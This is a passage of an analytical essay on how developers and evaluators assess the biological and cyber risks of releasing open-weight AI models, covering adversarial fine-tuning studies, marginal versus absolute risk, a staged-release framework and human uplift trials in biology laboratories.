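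METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Seven concerned how to draw out the model's capabilities, six proposed further tests, one proposed a safeguard, and three asked for information. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17. METR's table lists eight as implemented, and METR describes another as partly addressed, which may explain the difference.

One of the urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A mistake in that test could therefore have changed the overall verdict. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. After METR asked it to distinguish refusals from lack of skill, OpenAI also reported results for the version of gpt-oss with only its refusals removed.

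The unresolved recommendation was to publish clear criteria for "High" capability, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, considering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after the study came out, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. The models beat one expert baseline on the tacit knowledge test and missed another, and readers cannot tell which of the two OpenAI counted.

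The three reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had called highly urgent, and explained why it rejected the other three. One reviewer wanted to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same information. The second rejected recommendation was to make more use of software that picks the best of several attempts, which OpenAI expected to add little. The third was to score closed models' refusals as zero when comparing them with open models. OpenAI answered that its closed models seldom refuse these mostly harmless proxy tasks, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

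METR acknowledges limits on its independence. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it removed a passage about differences between the draft and the published study because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. OpenAI also restricted the review to improvements OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, so its involvement is a much stronger reason to trust the method than to agree with the decision.

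### Reports from 2026

*Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 report on open-weight policy, found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. Developers differ even on whether to test a fine-tuned version.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 11, 2026) covers a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and analysing code. Meta compared it with the open-weight models Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b. Meta left out hostile fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but said it intended to explore the approach in future.

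That assumption is weak for open weights, because an attacker without the expertise can use someone else's work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a skilled team can modify a model once and share the result, which ordinary users can then download.

Meta gave each model ten attempts at every cybersecurity challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 challenges in a public set, while the other three models solved 7, 10 and 11. None of the models fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Meta concluded that its model performed at or below the level of the others, that releasing it was unlikely to increase risk meaningfully, and that the risk was "moderate" under its own policy.

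The test could have detected only a very large difference. A score of 10 out of 40 has a 95 per cent Wilson interval from about 14 to 40 per cent, even before accounting for random variation between attempts. Meta also noticed that models sometimes described in general terms how to solve a challenge without carrying out the steps, and suspected safety training might be the cause. It acknowledged that a more comprehensive evaluation would use fine-tuning to test this.

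Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models in November 2026 and ran each automated biology test three times. Beam came first on a 100-question test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, with 61 per cent, but the top five models were within one point of each other. It came eighth on a broader test of molecular biology. Beam solved fewer cybersecurity challenges than the two strongest models, which each solved 31 of 50. Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" in all four of its categories, which means no material increase relative to comparable open-weight models.

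Reflection reports no results for a fine-tuned Beam, although it lists fine-tuning among the model's intended uses. The released model refused about 65 per cent of high-risk requests on one biology test, the second-highest rate of the 13 models. On one of four biology knowledge tests, excluding refusals raised Beam's score only slightly, from 37.9 to 39.8 per cent. Reflection did not separate refusals from wrong answers on the other three. Irregular, an outside security company, judged that Beam did not materially alter the cyber threat landscape "in its tested form", a sensible qualification because anyone can alter the model.

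Unlike OpenAI's study, the Beam report includes a trial with human participants. Twenty people without scientific training spent five hours writing a plan for a hazardous biological project, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. The average scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

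Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial is too small to establish that. If one Beam user in ten scored above zero, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it could compare the two models but not measure how much either one helped.

| Report | Model | Fine-tuned version tested? | Compared with | Repetition | Conclusion |
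|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Yes, for biology and cybersecurity | o3 and three open-weight models | 16 attempts per cyber challenge | Below o3 overall; small marginal risk |
| Meta, May 2026 | Code World Model | No | Three open-weight models | 10 attempts per cyber challenge | "Moderate" risk |
| Reflection, November 2026 | Beam | None reported | 12 open-weight models | Three runs of each automated biology test | "Limited" risk |

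At least one other developer, Thinking Machines, has followed OpenAI's example. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's tests of its Inkling models, including internal evaluations, tests by four independent organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to draw out worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

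### Marginal and absolute risk

All four developers justified their releases at least partly by comparing their models with ones that people could already download. There is a good case for this comparison, since an absolute standard could block a release that adds no risk and deny people its benefits.

Evaluators can also make the comparison in a few weeks with existing tests, whereas nobody knows exactly what score would show that a model is dangerous. But the comparison needs a shared baseline, which Zhang notes is often difficult to establish.

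The baseline for marginal risk can change during testing. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out. OpenAI then added both to its comparison and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The estimated marginal risk of gpt-oss fell within weeks because other companies had released these models.

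The main objection to the marginal test, raised by Bengio and colleagues, is that small increases accumulate. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on some test, experts would start to worry at 60, and developers treat any increase below 5 points as negligible. If each new release adds 4 points, the next five releases will all pass the marginal test, and the fifth will reach 60 without any developer having made an increase that its own policy counts as significant. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend also considering absolute risk, so that a series of releases does not gradually reach "High" or "Critical" without any clear jump.

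Each release can become part of the baseline for the next. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three earlier open-weight models, Meta then used gpt-oss as one of its own comparisons, and Reflection compared Beam with gpt-oss, Inkling and ten others. Beam adds almost nothing in marginal terms, but all 13 models in Reflection's results outscored typical experts on the pathogen test, which covers knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The models scored from 48 to 61 per cent, against 31 per cent for the experts. Such scores do not show that a model could help someone build a weapon, but even if one could, this result would look reassuring in a purely marginal assessment.

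One remedy is to keep a fixed comparison alongside the current one, such as the best open-weight model from a chosen year. OpenAI's definition of "High" already works this way, since it compares a model with the tools available in 2021. But the tests change too. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test had 70 questions when OpenAI used it and 96 when Reflection did, so the scores are not directly comparable. Rerunning an old model on the new version solves this, and because Reflection included gpt-oss, some of the accumulated change can be measured. A fine-tuned gpt-oss would be a better fixed point, but OpenAI did not release the versions it fine-tuned.

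Test scores capture only part of marginal risk. Two models with equal scores may differ in how easily people can fine-tune them, how often they make things up, or how much hardware they need. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so it could make a given level of skill available to people who cannot run a bigger model. Thinking Machines thinks it matters whether a new model goes beyond existing ones in dangerous capabilities, but that a release decision needs more than this. It also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, capacity for customisation, or ability to handle more than text could make harmful capabilities easier to use.

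### The November 2026 framework

The framework by Tse and colleagues treats worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing weights. It also calls for a separate comparison with existing tools and models to estimate the marginal risk. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models.

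The framework weighs where people might deploy the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. For an open-weight model, "what it can do" means what a well-resourced group could get out of it by fine-tuning. The same capability at release should therefore count as more dangerous in an open-weight model than in a closed one, whose developer can still monitor and restrict its use.

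The assessment places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can release the weights in full. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, and in the red zone, suspend it. The framework cites GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Z.AI first gave access to vetted security partners, then made the model available more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

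A model belongs in the green zone only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and maliciously fine-tuned variants. A developer can hardly judge that without testing such a variant or having strong evidence from a similar model. By this standard, the published tests of Code World Model and Beam would not be enough on their own to justify a full release, however well the released versions compared with their rivals.

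To deal with accumulated risk, the framework recommends that developers periodically review whether the threshold should move. But it gives no number for how large an accumulated increase is too large, and it leaves the zones to holistic judgement, so METR's complaint about OpenAI's unpublished criteria would apply here too. The framework also works against such a review by recommending lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. As closed models improve, an open-weight model at a fixed level of capability could qualify for less testing each year.

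## From test scores to what people can do

A model's score after fine-tuning may understate its capability, because another team might train the same model better. The score may also overstate what a person could do with the model, because answering questions about a job is easier than guiding a beginner through it. Both errors can affect the same score, and they don't necessarily cancel out.

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model to answer 60 per cent of questions about a harmless technical job correctly. Novices who use it get only 30 per cent right, because they ask badly and reject some good answers. They can put only half of those answers into practice, so their practical success rate is 15 per cent. A second team then trains the same model to 80 per cent. If novices lose the same proportions as before, their practical success rate rises to 20 per cent. The first team's score of 60 per cent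 was therefore 20 points below what the model could reach and 40 points above what novices could do even with the better version.

### Why a fine-tuning result is a lower bound

A score of 60 after fine-tuning shows that the model can reach 60, but ruling out 70 would require trying every method at every budget. People who download open weights can also keep working on them for years. In a February post on lessons from a biology trial, METR (2026) notes that outside developers may need months to build the tools and techniques that make a new model more useful. A test that ends before release cannot include tools and techniques developed afterward.

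Some lower bounds are probably much closer to the limit than others. If a team doubled its training budget twice and the score went from 52 to 57 to 60, the second doubling added less than the first and the method was nearing its limit, whereas a score that went from 50 to 55 to 60 would show no slowdown. Similar results from several teams working separately would be better evidence, since one team's levelling-off may reflect only its own approach. Published reports rarely include enough information for a reader to judge how close a lower bound is to the limit.

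The bound also holds only if nothing has inflated the score. If test questions leaked into the training data, or the grader rewarded longer answers, a model with a true capability of 50 might score 60.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

To find out how much a model's skill helps its users, researchers have to watch people use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The research group Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

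The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Network filters blocked AI tools for the second group. The first group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block hazardous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. They then worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed their results did not know which group each participant was in.

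The preregistered primary outcome was completing three core laboratory tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this its most demanding measure, and it proved harder than expected. Four people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

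That interval includes both a large handicap and a large benefit. The researchers had chosen the sample size assuming that 18.8 per cent would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4 per cent with language models. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The result still limits how large the uplift could have been. The interval excludes a threefold rise in the success rate, and the same counts are hard to reconcile with a rise of more than about 7 percentage points. METR gives 15 points as an example of an uplift that would matter for policy, and mid-2025 models almost certainly gave these novices less than that.

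On easier measures, Hong and colleagues found stronger signs that the models helped. On the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with language models and 55.3 per cent without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent (p = 0.025). These p-values come from one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. The language-model group also got further on average, with a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The 22 steps are much weaker evidence than 22 separate experiments would be, because the same people went through them one after another.

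The researchers fitted a statistical model to all five of the trial's tasks together. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the range that is 95 per cent probable under the statistical model) from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86 per cent. This suggests that language models probably give a modest benefit, but the researchers planned this analysis only after seeing the data.

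### Two readings of the result

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR. But novices who had o3 for eight weeks were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices with a search engine. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations, which have different implications for a fine-tuning test.

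The benchmarks may measure the wrong thing. Experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also needs tacit knowledge, which a demonstration may convey better than text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the group using language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without them became more convinced that they would have helped.

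The other explanation is that participants used the models poorly. Forty per cent of the language-model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph may be the easiest way to show a model what has gone wrong. If so, the trial understated how much the models could help a practised user. The evidence for this is weak, because participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at cell culture.

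The trial was also easier than reality in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain their own materials, and worked on separate tasks that they never had to combine into one process. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that a successful participant could run a complete project. They also say their result may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, because models, tools and users' skills will improve.

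Even a large uplift in the laboratory would not raise the danger in the same proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey of subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. They expected that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. These are opinions about a hypothetical result, but they show that the respondents thought harm depends on much more than laboratory skill.

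### What the transcripts showed

Many people took the trial as evidence that hands-on skill was the real barrier. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and the RAND Corporation reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that a good part of the failure had happened before any lab work began (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

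One of the three core tasks begins with a planning step that a person can do entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 60 people in the language-model group requested materials for this task, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task. The other 44 appeared to have planned correctly and then failed at the bench, which would put the success rate of the hands-on work at 21 per cent.

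But many of the 56 had asked for other items as well as the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven of the 60 had used a wrong combination, and another four had the right materials but an unsuitable method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded. Twelve of them did, which is 41 per cent, about double the earlier figure.

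The transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice. About half of those who started the task went to the bench with a plan that could not work, so a lack of tacit knowledge cannot explain all the failures. It still explains some of them, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan also failed.

Rodriguez and colleagues present the 41 per cent as an upper figure, and it is best read that way, because people who ended up with a workable plan despite unreliable advice may also have been more careful or more able at the bench. The recount is also of little use for comparing the two groups without the same recount for the internet-only group, some of whom presumably planned badly too.

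More important for anyone relying on the trial today, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made. The older models were also much worse at handling badly written questions, which are what novices tend to write. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This calculation is generous, for the reason just given, and it covers only one of the three tasks. Nobody has yet repeated the trial with newer models, so only the improvement in advice has been measured. I think most readers would find it reasonable to guess that results would improve too.

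### Novices at a computer

A second 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere gave novices questions and coding tasks from eight biology tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several language models got over 17 per cent right, compared with about 5 per cent for those with only the internet.

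The paper mistakenly describes this as 4.16 times more accurate. Accuracy was about 3.4 times as high. The 4.16 is an odds ratio (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The choice of ratio matters when comparing studies. For Active Site's cell culture result, the ratio of success rates is 1.25, but the odds ratio is about 1.8.

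| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Time allowed | 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Success meant | Passing three physical tasks | A correct answer or working code |
| Internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |
| With language models | 5.2% | Over 17% |
| Ratio of success rates | 0.79 | About 3.4 |

The most obvious reason for the difference is that a model can produce complete answers to a computer-based test, so a participant who copies a correct answer gets full marks. In the laboratory, a correct answer is only the first step, and a mistake in any of several later steps can make the experiment fail. The laboratory control group also had eight weeks to learn from videos and its own failures, which probably narrowed the models' advantage.

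One of Zhang and colleagues' tests fits this explanation. For a long virology task, they gave every participant the key scientific paper, and people with language models no longer did better, averaging 0.534 compared with 0.582 for those without. They suspect the paper already supplied what the models would otherwise have helped people find. However, they had accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, so the result is weak support.

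Even in on-screen tests, which required no laboratory skill, novices using models scored well below the best model working alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent and the novices scored 25. On a test of practical research questions, the scores were 61 and 42. Using the model's score to predict the user's would therefore have given a large overestimate on both tests.

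Novices using models scored 28 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, while the best model working alone scored 21 per cent. But a few participants had found questions from the test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

The study was small for such broad conclusions. Ten people without a scientific background did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, with scientific training and some programming experience, mostly did one long task each. Participants knew which condition they were in, which may have affected their effort. Novices with models outscored experts on three of four tests, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no language models. These limitations seem unlikely to explain away a threefold difference, but they make its exact size doubtful.

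### A common measure of uplift

Comparing these studies would be easier if they reported the same quantity. Vaccaro and colleagues propose the harmful capability uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means that the AI made no difference. On the primary outcome of the laboratory trial, U was 0.79. A second ratio measures synergy by dividing the performance of people with AI by that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. On the molecular biology test above, that ratio is about 0.5, so novices using the model scored about half as high as the model did alone.

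If people without AI never succeed and people with it sometimes do, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the AI has made something newly possible. That is sensible, but a small trial can produce an infinite U by chance. If 2 per cent of novices could succeed unaided, about one in five trials with a control group of 76 would have no successes in that group.

Their review of earlier work shows how little there is to compare. It lists nine public evaluations of people using AI on harmful tasks. Four give no ratio, four do not state the number of participants, and only one has public data. The reported ratios range from 0.94 to 2.5.

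The framework also addresses proxy tasks, the harmless tasks researchers use because they cannot ask volunteers to do something dangerous. Researchers hope that uplift on a proxy predicts uplift on the real task, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing this. Experts would rate each task on features such as complexity, required knowledge and duration, and a formula would turn the ratings into a similarity score. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to learn how similar two tasks must be for uplift on one to predict uplift on the other. They can do this only with safe tasks, so the last step, from the nearest safe task to the dangerous one, always relies on the similarity score.

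The scheme is still a sketch. In the paper's worked example, which uses coefficients chosen for illustration, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88 per cent chance that the proxy is valid. With the same coefficients, a similarity of zero would still give a 68 per cent chance. The bar for validity is also low. In one place, the paper sets the minimum correlation between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target at 0.25. At that level, uplift on the proxy accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in uplift on the target.

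### Forecasting uplift from benchmark scores

Human trials are too slow to repeat for every model, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating the result from tests of the model alone. Researchers would take past trials and fit an equation of the form

U = β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ

where each BM is the model's score on one benchmark and each β is the weight that best fits the past results. For a new model, they would put its benchmark scores into the equation and read off a forecast. They would run a new human trial only as a spot check, or when the forecast passed a threshold set in advance.

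Fitting the weights requires many measured values of U, from trials that used the same kind of task and participant but different models. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten observations per weight, so three benchmarks would need about 30. With 75 people per model, as in Active Site's trial, that is 2,250 participants, plus any control groups. METR points out that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing several models in one trial would save money. But each value of U would still be very uncertain (for example, 0.79 with a range of 0.24 to 2.62), so the fitted equation would be of little use for forecasting.

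The equation may also overestimate how much a fine-tuned model helps a beginner. Among general models, those with higher benchmark scores also tend to be better at other things that help a beginner, such as explaining clearly and making sense of a vague question. The equation would attribute the effect of these abilities to the benchmark scores, but fine-tuning can raise the scores without improving the other abilities.

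Suppose, with invented numbers, that past trials give U = 0.8 + 0.02 × score. The forecast uplift is then 1.64 for a baseline model that scores 42 and 2.0 for its fine-tuned version, which scores 60. If the model gained those 18 points by learning the answer format, its true uplift has not changed. If the training also made its explanations terse and technical, the uplift may have fallen. The forecast can also understate the gain, when training improves a skill that matters in practice but that none of the benchmarks cover.

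Finding out would require including fine-tuned models, alongside their baselines, in the trials that supply the data. None of the trials described here did so. Participants in the trials by Active Site and by Zhang and colleagues used the developers' general models, and Reflection's 20 planners used Beam and Kimi K3 as released. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much a fine-tuned model helps a person compared with the same model before fine-tuning.

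### The case for testing the model alone

There are good reasons for that gap. A trial would need three groups: one without a model, one with the baseline and one with the fine-tuned version. If 20 per cent of people succeeded with the baseline and 30 per cent with the fine-tuned model, the trial would need about 290 people per group, or 870 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would also be giving hundreds of strangers a model trained for a hazardous field and teaching them to use it.

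Testing the model alone avoids that risk and is far quicker. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after getting access. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Model tests are also easier to repeat. Evaluators can give the same questions to the baseline, the fine-tuned model and the reference on the same day, and to new models the next year. A repeat of a human trial needs new participants, because people who have spent eight weeks in a laboratory are no longer novices.

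Cost is a weaker reason to prefer benchmarks to trials than it seems. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, and the cost of creating two leading biology benchmarks at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Rerunning a benchmark is cheap, but much of a benchmark's value for safety lay in showing that models were worse than experts, and models now overtake experts on most new benchmarks within months. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on the questions it answered in a virology test where the expert baseline is 21.6 per cent. A rise to 70 per cent would be very little evidence of whether a novice could do more with the model.

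Better tests can close part of the gap between test scores and what people can do. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that require a model to interpret raw experimental data, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. Earlier benchmarks relied on charts and pictures selected for scientific papers, which are tidier than what a beginner would photograph. A test like this still doesn't measure how a beginner would perform with the model's help.

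METR proposes running quick tests on every new model and a large human trial perhaps twice a year. The trial would check whether people were still interpreting the quick test results correctly. If it showed more uplift than expected, the developer could tighten the safeguards on models already in use.

As METR says, that only works if the release is reversible to some degree. An open-weight release is not, so the human evidence has to come before it. Developers could partly solve this by using evidence from a trial on a closed model. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly three to seven months, and Active Site published its paper six months after the trial ended. Results from a trial on today's best closed model could therefore come out at about the time an open-weight model of similar ability is ready for release. They would give the developer some evidence about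 the model as released, but the developer would still have to estimate the effect of fine-tuning from test scores.
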